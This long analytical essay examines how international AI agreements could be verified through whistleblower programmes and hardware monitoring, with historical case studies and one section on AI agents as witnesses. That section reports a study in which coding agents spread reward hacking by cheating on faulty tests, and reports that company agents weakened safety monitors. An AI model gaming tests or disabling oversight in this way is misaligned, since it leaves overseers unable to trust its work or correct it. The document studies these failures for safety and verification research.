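Colleagues are more likely to expose a violation in a large project than in a small one. If each of 200 people has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. With eight people, it is about 8%. This is a problem for combining Melman's argument with Barnett's, since a project small enough to escape a chip registry is also less likely to leak. The chances are also rarely independent, because people who work together on a secret project tend to share loyalties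 and fears.

Other writers added incentives. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wanted the United Nations to reward informants and arrange asylum for them and their families. Szilard suggested a tax-free award of $1 million, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved false. Interest in such proposals faded later in the 1960s as the Cold War intensified and satellites gave governments another way to check on each other.

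The physicist Joseph Rotblat revived the idea after the Cold War in *Societal Verification* (1993). He proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require every member state to give its citizens the legal right and duty to report violations to an international authority. Scientists would also form watchdog organisations, which would keep a register of people with relevant skills and notice if someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. Unexplained recruitment or large purchases of equipment would also be warning signs.

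Rotblat was encouraged by a 1958 opinion poll in six countries. In each country, at least half the people interviewed said they would report a secret attempt to make nuclear weapons. The figure was 84% among scientists and engineers and 69% among everyone else, though scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5% of the samples. It is also much easier to tell a pollster you would report an attempt than to inform on an employer or a government.

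A government could stay out of the treaty. Rotblat thought that other countries would treat this as a sign that it wanted nuclear weapons and respond with economic sanctions and import controls. A government could also join and then intimidate its citizens, and he accepted that inspectors would have to be much more vigilant in countries that were not democracies. Citizens could also keep quiet, and many would, since groups of all kinds punish members who inform on them. Rotblat mentions Mordechai Vanunu, who spent many years in prison after revealing details of Israel's nuclear programme.

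False reports would be another problem, particularly if a government planned a violation and wanted to discredit the system first. Rotblat proposed ignoring anonymous reports and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. California law, by contrast, requires large AI developers to accept anonymous reports, which protects frightened employees but makes it harder to check who is making the claim.

We do not know how well a legal duty to report would work. Rotblat was surprised that nobody had tried one, and almost twenty years later Bansak still described serious obstacles to social verification. Neither writer meant social verification to replace inspection. Rotblat thought that technical methods that were 90% to 95% effective were good enough for other weapons, but that a complete ban on nuclear weapons needed almost perfect detection. He wanted citizens' reports to help close the gap.

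### The warning against mirror life

Biologists have recently made a more promising attempt. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life uses one form almost exclusively. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise it and natural predators might be unable to eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

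In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. According to GMWatch, they called for a ban on research to create mirror bacteria and urged funders not to fund it. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards mirror life. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a project to build mirror cells (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*).

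The response was quick. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, a German government advisory committee supported the main findings, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* reported in 2026 that no group was known to be trying to make a mirror organism, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. The accounts may differ on whether such work includes making parts that a mirror cell would need, which laboratories are still doing.

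Scientists disagree most about those parts. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble a mirror cell's proteins, could help manufacture drugs but would also be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write a later warning, wants the limit set well short of the final danger, so that a small breach doesn't lead directly to disaster. Others consider ribosome research an acceptable tool. By February 2026 no major scientific body had imposed even the narrower moratorium on research aimed directly at mirror life.

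Some researchers doubt the danger itself. The biochemist David Perrin says that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells and that the evidence they would evade immune systems is weak. The molecular biologist Andrew Ellington, quoted in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly with natural ones.

The best-known dissenter is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China. SNS's *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026) describes him as the only leading researcher in the field who did not sign a joint article in *Nature* calling for a moratorium. Zhu (2025), in *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, called for informed debate among people with different views. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that he has since said mirror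 organisms are far beyond present science, and that his laboratory continues to make mirror molecules. Zhu is not known to be trying to build a mirror bacterium, so he hasn't broken the narrow rule that most of his colleagues support. But the warning itself would not give anyone the power to stop him or others if they decided to break that rule.

Funders have more power, because they can withhold money. Mirror bacteria are expected to take ten years or more to create. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, estimate that a concerted effort to create them sooner would cost $500 million to $1 billion. But they caution that a researcher whom one funder turns down may find another, so as many funders as possible would need to join in. They also think new policies will eventually be necessary. Some of the scientists who issued the warning agree, writing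 in Think Global Health that "scientific self-restraint is not enough".

Ireland reports a similar shift among experts in discussions run by RAND, a research organisation. Many initially felt that self-regulation might be enough, but after working through scenarios in which it failed, many concluded that existing controls were too weak.

Mirror life is an unusually easy case for peer restraint. Nobody has made it, safer methods could provide most of its likely benefits, and scientists who give it up lose little. An AI company, however, may lose customers, investors and staff to a rival if it gives up a more capable model.

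## The case for using both

A company that might lose customers by holding back has less to fear if it can check that its rivals are holding back too, and the same is true of governments. Most designs for such checks combine devices with people, because employees can still report violations that have been hidden from a power meter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Five include whistleblower protections, alongside measures such as chip registries and inspections.

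### Six layers

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed design. It covers agreements between states about work that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. The owners and users of large clusters first declare what they have and what they do with it. Inspectors must then check four things:

- the declared work happened as described;
- it obeyed the rules;
- the declared clusters did no other large jobs;
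- nobody has a hidden cluster.

A cheater will choose whichever of these four the inspectors are worst at checking, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each a group of similar methods that can cover all four.

One layer is on-chip logging, which is harder to evade with secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved basic software. Logging gives the clearest view of the computation of any layer. But the chip that does the computation also keeps the record, and its owner may be trying to break the chip's security. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module. If four million H100s turned out to be insecure, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

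Inspectors could use network taps to compare a sample of the data passing between chips with the declared job. Owners could add some taps to existing clusters, but capturing all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign nearby hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping only the lines between a data centre and the outside world. The device would store a short digital fingerprint of everything that passed through. Inspectors would later pick fingerprints at random and ask the owner for the matching data. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999^3200) of finding at least one false record. The device is still a design, and it would work only if nobody had run another cable out of the building.

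Inspectors would use analogue sensors, such as power meters, to estimate how much computation the chips had done, then subtract the amount needed for the declared jobs. A large remainder would suggest secret work, although a small secret job could fall within the margin of error. Inspectors would also rerun random pieces of the declared jobs to see whether the results were roughly the same.

The three personnel-based layers, like Melman's "inspection by the people", rely on the difficulty of getting a large group to keep a secret. Whistleblowers report deliberately, while interviewers look for what staff reveal by accident, such as contradictory accounts. Intelligence agencies recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers without needing the suspected country's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence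 agencies.

### How people and devices cover each other's gaps

Governments could start using the personnel layers, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, soon because they need no new technology and have long precedent. Scher and Thiergart say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed need years of research first, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective.

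Baker and colleagues agree that the personnel layers are simple, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A government that wanted to cheat could pick a small team, vet its members and watch them closely. This caution seems right, because the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme protects employees from companies, while an engineer who exposes a secret state project needs protection from a government.

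Personnel layers are more useful when inspectors also have devices, because insiders can expose tampering with them. A state that wants to defeat a chip's security features might need engineers to find a flaw, technicians to alter chips in a data centre, or factory staff to substitute a compromised design. One expert with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at a manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, since it requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Each device therefore adds to the number of people a cheating state must trust. A few loyal engineers might be able to run a banned job in an ordinary data centre without devices, but where devices are installed they would also need hardware specialists, or else a hidden site with its own builders, security guards and suppliers.

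Devices are weakest at hidden sites, because nobody can attach a sensor to a cluster they haven't found. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as dangerous work comes to need fewer chips. They cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s may have the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. They suggest whistleblower programmes as a complement, but note that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

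Invented figures can illustrate what whistleblowers could add. If devices catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but only 20% in hidden ones, a cheat will use a hidden one. If insiders independently report half of all violations, the chance of catching the hidden project rises from 20% to 60% (1 − 0.8 × 0.5). In a declared data centre, the same reporting rate raises it only from 95% to 97.5%. But a cheat would probably choose the most loyal staff for the hidden site. If insiders there report only one violation in ten, the chance of catching the project falls to 28%.

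### A channel for whistleblowers

Encrypted email may not protect an engineer whose employer or government can film the room or put spyware on the computer. Baker and colleagues therefore want potential whistleblowers to meet inspectors in person. A developer would regularly send relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors had secured. Because colleagues would go too, and every visit could last the same amount of time, nobody could tell from the visits who had made a report.

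The largest firms in the supply chain have around 100,000 employees each, so they would mainly send the people whose work mattered most. A dishonest firm might leave out the people who knew about a violation, or send impostors in their place. Inspectors could look up visitors' publications and test whether they had the knowledge their jobs required. The impostors could also report the deception.

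Employees may have evidence of a violation without realising it. To help them recognise it, the developer would load some of its declarations, such as its training code and how it divides compute between projects, onto an office computer. Staff could then read the parts that concerned their own work. The engineer who found the unreviewed pathogen project, for example, might read a declaration that the run had stopped and tell the inspectors it was false.

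A representative of each side would supervise, but neither would be able to see the screen or keyboard. This would stop the inspectors from reading the code and make it harder for the employer to intimidate the engineer. The inspectors would take away only a digital fingerprint of the declarations, which they would use to check that the company had given the same declarations elsewhere.

The two sides would agree in advance what inspectors could ask and what employees could disclose. An employee could describe a violation and suggest where to look for evidence, but could not hand over copies of models, data or code. Employees could tell their employer if inspectors pressed them for trade secrets. A programme could also reward reports, but only those it had confirmed independently, which would give people less reason to invent violations.

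Baker and colleagues concede that a state might divide up its work so thoroughly, and choose such loyal staff, that every accomplice would lie. A secure office can hide an informant's visit, but if only three people knew about a run, inspecting it would still cast suspicion on all three.

### Finding secret research projects

The channel works best at companies that inspectors already know about. Scher also considers undeclared projects, in a study of how governments could verify a ban on certain kinds of AI research. The study lists 28 methods: eight for finding covert projects, twelve for monitoring declared organisations, five for checking how known chips are used, and three for keeping dangerous models and knowledge from spreading.

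Scher ranks the methods in each group by an informal judgement of their costs and benefits. For covert projects, Scher ranks whistleblowers first and intelligence gathering second, and thinks these would probably be the most effective ways to find such projects. The ranking isn't based on tests of the methods, but the reasoning is plausible. Even a team with very few chips has to recruit people, and researchers tend to write down their ideas and results. This advantage would shrink if AI systems took over most of the research.

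For declared organisations, Scher prefers automated checks, such as software that reviews their code for banned methods. These checks could also help detect secret teams. A team might develop a new training method on a small hidden cluster, then need a much larger one to make full use of it. Inspectors who reviewed the code on large clusters could notice an unpublished method, unless the team also had a large hidden cluster.

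One of the 28 methods, research into better lie detection, is contentious. Scher lists it because even an unreliable signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues accept that it could make interviews more robust, but decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher wrote with three colleagues, would make several of these methods legal duties. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, one-hundredth of California's threshold, along with research that advances towards superintelligence. To check the research ban, the United States and China could interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on closely related ones. They could also track where these people worked and place auditors inside high-risk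 organisations.

The treaty would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, and cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented a report. Member states would offer them asylum, travel documents and safe transit. According to the commentary, the main nuclear treaty and its inspection system have no explicit whistleblower protections. The draft does not promise rewards, since countries might see them as payment for disloyalty.

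Two provisions weaken the scheme. The researcher's home state may oversee the interviews, to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. But a researcher who knows about a secret state project is unlikely to mention it in front of one of that state's officials. Treaty members may also request an inspection of a suspicious site, but the Executive Council must approve the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. They could still investigate each other through their intelligence services.

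### What remains of the alternative

In all of these designs, colleagues help detect and report violations, while an authority judges them and decides what to do. Under the draft treaty, the Executive Council can call for sanctions against a violator, and members may attack data centres as a last resort. An authority is also needed when devices detect the violations. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says the methods it covers detect violations but do not enforce compliance on their own, so governments must investigate suspicious cases and act on those they confirm.

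A supporter of peer monitoring could fairly object that these proposals mostly concern treaties between rival states. They assume an authority from the start, so they can't show that one is necessary inside a single company, where a colleague might back down when challenged. But the whistleblower channel lets people speak to inspectors in private because it may not be safe to confront those around them. That is a reason not to rely on colleagues objecting to each other's work, which is central to peer monitoring but has almost no role in the channel.

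People could still do the work of some monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues say that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. A government that could count on insiders to speak up might therefore not need as much intrusive monitoring. Scher describes whistleblowing as minimally invasive and hard to misuse, whereas some other methods in the catalogue would put monitoring software on researchers' work computers or ban personal devices from the workplace.

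Insiders could also make the remaining devices less intrusive. Inspectors could use one sensor per rack of servers instead of one per chip if they accepted a larger margin of error. They could accept that more easily if they expected staff to report any large secret job. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to an ambiguous sign by asking for clarification, then running a focused investigation, and using more intrusive checks only if doubts remain. Inspectors would know where to start if an insider had made a credible report.

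This reply is convincing for large projects in countries where employees can speak safely. It is much weaker where staff are few or frightened, since a government would want more devices to make up for their silence. The proposals also generally don't trade one kind of monitoring for the other. Baker and colleagues value the layers partly because they overlap. The draft treaty would monitor AI researchers and also require every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Unless negotiators agree to give up some device monitoring in return for good whistleblower programmes, using both could simply increase surveillance of machines and people.

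| Method | What it can detect | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip features | Jobs that differ from what the owner declared | A security flaw, or chips that lack the feature |
| Network taps | Undeclared jobs in a known cluster, or their results leaving it | A connection without a tap |
| Analogue sensors | Large amounts of computation that declared jobs don't explain | A job small enough to fall within the margin of error |
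| Satellite images | Undeclared data centres with roughly 10,000 H100s or more | A smaller or disguised site |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything a willing insider knows about, including tampering and hidden sites | A small, loyal or frightened team |
| Interviews | Contradictions between what staff say and what the owner declared | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Secret projects, including those in uncooperative countries | Good counter-intelligence |

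## How much dangerous work colleagues can see

Peer monitoring depends first on how many people would know about a dangerous project. Melman's "inspection by the people" assumed that a major violation needs a large workforce. Building frontier AI models has required one so far, but a company can hide a project's purpose from most of its staff, and AI systems are taking over some of the work.

### Counting the witnesses

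Baker and colleagues counted the names in the published credits for three models, all now old. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, including 85 "core contributors". Meta listed 529 for Llama 3 (222 core), and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini (712 core).

These figures are only a loose guide to the number of potential witnesses. Each developer decided who counted as a contributor. The lists probably leave out people who could notice some kinds of violation, such as data-centre maintenance staff and suppliers' employees. OpenAI's list also leaves out the Microsoft staff who helped with GPT-4's infrastructure. But a listed contributor who spent three months removing duplicate web pages from the training data would probably know nothing about a pathogen test.

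If n people know about a breach and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as in the calculation for Melman's proposal. With p at 1%, that chance is about 5% for five witnesses and 94% for 287, the number of contributors to GPT-4.

People on a secret project are rarely independent of one another, so the last column of the table assumes a 50% chance that the leaders chose the whole group for its loyalty and nobody will report. Otherwise, each member has the usual 1% chance of reporting.

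| People who know | Independent, p = 0.1% | Independent, p = 1% | p = 1%, but an even chance that all stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 5% | 2% |
| 85 | 8% | 57% | 29% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% | 47% |
| 1,254 | 71% | over 99% | 50% |

All the probabilities are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. A large enough group of independent witnesses will almost certainly produce a report. But when the leaders may have chosen a loyal group, the chance of a report in this example never exceeds 50%, however many people join the project.

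A few outside witnesses can make more difference than hundreds of extra insiders. If 50 outsiders also know about the 85-person project, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report rises from 29% to 57%. Hiding a project can require help from outsiders. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites and has to hire one of the few companies with experience of underwater data centres. The contractor's staff would know about the building but might not know that the work inside it broke a rule.

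### Large secrets that held

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that large secrets do not always leak. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. It then expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed vaccines and other medical products. Estimates of the programme's total workforce go as high as about 60,000.

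Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, especially after anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. No senior insider revealed the programme's scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France.

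If each of 60,000 people had independently had a 1% chance of exposing the programme, it would almost certainly not have stayed secret. For a 50% chance of secrecy, each person's chance of exposing it would have to be about 1 in 87,000. Soviet citizens had strong reasons to keep quiet, but fear alone is unlikely to explain a number that small.

Much of the rest of the explanation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing work so that each person knows only what their own task requires. Managers also used cover stories, which they called legends. They told many junior staff that their institute did civilian microbiology, and told some people with a higher clearance that the work was for defence against an enemy's germs. If only 500 people understood the real purpose, a 50% chance that none of them talked would require each to have about a 1 in 720 chance of talking, which is much easier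 to believe.

The case is also a problem for supporters of state oversight. The convention did not provide for inspectors, and equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so satellite pictures of the buildings revealed little about their purpose. An insider revealed what other methods had missed, but he did so more than 15 years after the treaty, and his report did not end the programme. Britain and the United States pressed Moscow in private, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme only in 1992.

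The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of those at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned that they had been helping to make a bomb only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Soviet intelligence already knew, because Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and others at the Los Alamos laboratory had passed on details of the design. The army had wanted to limit what each scientist there knew, as it did with the workers at Oak Ridge, but Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that they discuss the whole problem together because he thought they would solve it faster.

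AI companies face the same trade-off. The engineer found the unreviewed pathogen project in a shared log of experiments, which exists because researchers work faster when they can see each other's results. A manager who wanted to hide the project could take it out of the log, ask the data team for biology papers without saying why, and show the test scores to only a few people. If only 12 of the 287 contributors knew what the project was for, and each still had a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of a report would fall from 94% to 11%. But the secrecy would lead to repeated mistakes and slower work, and some of the other 275 might wonder why the log had gaps.

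Silence on the Soviet scale seems unlikely at an AI company in a free country, where an employee can resign and call a journalist. The Soviet case is a better guide to what a government could hide. But compartmentalisation does not depend on fear. A company can use it for ordinary reasons, such as protecting trade secrets, so staff may not take it as a sign that something is wrong.

### Fewer people on each project

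AI systems may reduce the number of people who see dangerous work, even at a company that hides nothing. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, finish research tasks without human help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents.

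Peer monitoring depends partly on which tasks agents take over. Agents succeeded 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users, but 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems. A person watching training runs would be among the first to notice that a model had passed a limit on a test for dangerous abilities. If agents do that job instead, the company may lose some of its best-placed witnesses before it loses many of its programmers.

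OpenAI has not replaced its researchers. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, estimated that agents did about three days of work for each day a human researcher worked (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many people the agents could replace, since researchers still choose the work and agents do limited pieces of it. OpenAI maintains that "humans are still central to AI development" (Udinmwen 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

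OpenAI's staff seem willing to work in smaller teams. Asked a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. If a project with 85 knowledgeable people shrank by that much, 51 would remain, and the chance of a report would drop from 57% to 40%. For the moment, OpenAI is also putting more people on safety. EconoTimes reports that the number of workweeks contributed to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, partly because of new hires. People who work on safety are more likely than most to recognise a dangerous result.

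If automation eventually leaves five people on a project that once had 85, each would have to be about 16% likely to report, rather than 1%, to keep the chance of a report at 57%. They might be somewhat more likely to report, because each would understand more of the project and feel more responsible for it. But five loyal people are much easier to find than 85. Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI systems do all the engineering, organisations will still have leaders, people who oversee the systems in use, and staff who build and maintain data centres. However, the leaders may be the ones breaking the rule, and a maintenance technician can't tell what a model is learning.

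Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument about political power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who wanted to seize power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, who could refuse or warn someone. A leader whose AI systems could do those jobs would need far fewer people. The writers worry about heads of companies and governments who might have sole use of the most capable systems, and about models secretly trained to serve one person. A small group that skipped safety reviews would escape its colleagues' notice in the same way. The argument applies in full only when AI systems can do nearly all of the work. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to finish more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

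Automation can also create evidence, because a company can store every instruction it gives to an agent and everything the agent does, whereas conversations between engineers often go unrecorded. One person with access to those records might learn more than dozens of colleagues once knew. But the company decides who has access, and it can delete the records.

### AI agents as witnesses

If AI agents do the engineering work, perhaps they could also report it. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train these agents to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove this training, but the staff who removed it could report this. The safeguard is modest because removing the training might take only a few people.

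If a thousand agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, they are also not independent witnesses, because they will tend to respond to a violation in the same way. A flaw that stops one from reporting may stop nearly all of them. The advantage is that a model that reports reliably may do so every time.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on how agents respond to each other's misconduct. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would always fail it. Vaid told the agents not to tamper with the tests or write code to suit particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they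 couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to pass the faulty test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code submissions, each labeled as accepted or not. Of the agents whose record contained an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Part of this effect came from one sentence telling agents that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Among agents working alone who saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see it. Many agents therefore seem to have treated acceptance by an automatic check as permission to cheat, although their written instructions still forbade it.

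Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats. The next agent saw the cheat in the record, nearly always labelled as rejected, and in 59 of the 172 cases it copied the cheat or cheated in another way. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass, which correct code can't do. A note that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalised the cheat cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

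Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and submissions had no labels. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%, but all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

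Objections from honest agents worked well if they came early. A chat message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule held cheating to 20% when the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated despite the same message when the record showed the cheat as accepted. When one of six teammates had cheated and the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. A warning written above an honest agent's code in the shared record made almost no difference.

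These results are bad news for a company that hopes its agents will keep each other honest without supervision. They are weaker evidence about whether agents would report a violation, because Vaid planted the warnings. The experiments therefore show what happens when an agent objects, not how often one would object unprompted. Vaid does cite a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no way to stop it from spreading. Every task in Vaid's experiments was also a programming problem with one faulty test, which is very different from a chief executive's secret project.

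The choice of model also makes a large difference. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is encouraging, but telling a user about a broken test is much easier than exposing the user. The result also doesn't show that Anthropic's models are always safer. Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, far more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to copy a teammate's reward hacks.

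Agents can weaken monitoring as well as carry it out. In October, OpenAI said that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes. A company that relied on agents for monitoring would therefore need another way to check the agents. Scher points out that monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people closely. This is a good reason to monitor AI systems more, but someone still has to read the results and be free to act on them.

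### Work that no colleague sees

A researcher who works alone has no colleagues who could notice dangerous work. Scher thinks that rogue academics and other researchers with few resources would probably make slow progress, if any, unless they found a new approach to AI. Slow progress would leave more time to discover them, and some might reveal themselves by publishing results because they believe in the work. But AI agents could give one person the equivalent of a research team, and agents are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, particularly if the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

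A closed state project may employ many people, but its leaders can keep them away from foreigners. Scher thinks such a project would be harder to find than past secret weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only part of AI research with a notable physical footprint. Outsiders depend mainly on intelligence agencies and the occasional defector to learn about these projects. Scher's other suggestions include sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who is willing to join.

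A ban would change who remained in the field. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. This would remove most of the danger from ordinary companies, because their staff mostly obey the law. But the people who carried on would be those least bothered by the ban, and they would tend to work with others who felt the same way.

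The members of such a group may all know what is happening and not want to stop it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, made the nerve agent sarin at its own compound and killed people with it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, nine months before its attack on the Tokyo subway. Neighbours gave the first warnings when they complained of foul smells around the compound, and police later found traces of sarin by-products in the soil, but people living near an AI project would have much less to notice.

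People outside cults can also share a dangerous aim. Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy head of Biopreparat, knew that its work was offensive, but he later said he had believed that the United States had a similar programme. He changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991 and emigrated to the United States the following year. Researchers at an AI company could similarly believe that a rival was doing the same dangerous work as they were, and if they were wrong, their colleagues would probably be wrong too.

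## What criminology shows about informal control

For peer monitoring to work, colleagues who can see a dangerous project and don't share its aims still have to act. Criminologists have studied the same problem in city neighbourhoods under the name informal social control, in which residents sometimes deal with misconduct themselves by telling off a teenager, shaming a neighbour or calling the police. The research mostly concerns burglary, graffiti and street violence, but it includes experiments, which the debate about AI lacks.

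### Collective efficacy in Chicago

Researchers had known for decades that violence was concentrated in poor neighbourhoods with a high turnover of residents, but they disagreed about why. In 1997, Robert Sampson, Stephen Raudenbush and Felton Earls argued in *Science* that most people everywhere want safe streets, but some neighbourhoods are better than others at getting them. The three researchers called this ability collective efficacy, and defined it as trust among neighbours combined with a willingness to intervene for the common good. They thought the two went together because people rarely intervene when they mistrust or fear their neighbours, or when the rules are unclear.

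To measure it, they divided Chicago into 343 neighbourhoods of about 8,000 people each. In 1995 interviewers visited 8,782 residents at home and asked two sets of five questions:

- For informal control, they asked how likely neighbours were to intervene if children were skipping school, spraying graffiti or being rude to an adult, if a fight broke out in front of the resident's house, or if the local fire station faced budget cuts.
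- For trust, they asked whether people in the neighbourhood helped each other, were close-knit, could be trusted, got along and shared the same values.

Neighbourhoods that scored high on one set usually scored high on the other (the correlation was 0.80), so the researchers combined them into a single measure.

About 26 people answered for each neighbourhood, and they often disagreed. The researchers therefore used a statistical model with three levels:

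- a person's answer = that person's overall view + an adjustment for the question + error;
- a person's overall view = the neighbourhood average + a personal difference;
- the neighbourhood average = the city average + a neighbourhood difference.

The model adjusted for the question because people agree more readily with some statements than others. It also adjusted for 11 characteristics of the people interviewed, such as age, income and home ownership. Otherwise a neighbourhood might have scored well only because the people interviewed there happened to be older homeowners.

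Only 21% of the variation in people's views was between neighbourhoods, and the rest was between people in the same neighbourhood. But averaging the views within each neighbourhood removes much of the personal variation. The measure's reliability was 0.80 with 20 people per neighbourhood and 0.91 with 50, on a scale where 1 means no random error.

The researchers then compared collective efficacy with three measures of violence: how much residents said they had noticed, whether anyone in their household had been a victim, and how many homicides the police recorded. All three were lower where collective efficacy was higher, even after the researchers controlled for poverty, immigration and residential stability. In a neighbourhood that scored two standard deviations higher than another, roughly the gap between a high-scoring and a low-scoring area, residents had 30% lower odds of being victims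 and the expected homicide rate was 40% lower. Collective efficacy also seemed to explain part of the effect of poverty, since the link between disadvantage and homicide shrank by about a third once the model included collective efficacy.

Neighbourhoods where people had many friends and relatives nearby tended to have more collective efficacy, but collective efficacy predicted violent crime far better than those ties did. An AI company could likewise have friendly teams whose members never question each other's experiments.

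### Expectations and causes

The Chicago survey measured what people expected their neighbours to do, and nobody checked whether the neighbours did it. This is a serious weakness, because people's stated views of the authorities can differ widely from what they say they would do. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) cites a survey in which 93% of black respondents said they would report a burglary to the police, although only 35% expected the police to take them seriously. Among white respondents, the figures were 90% and 60%. Neither question measured how many people would actually report a burglary.

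Researchers also disagree about whether to combine trust and willingness to intervene in one measure, since later studies have not always found that the two occur together. The distinction matters at work because engineers who trust each other may find it easier to ask an awkward question, or may assume that a colleague has a good reason for skipping a review.

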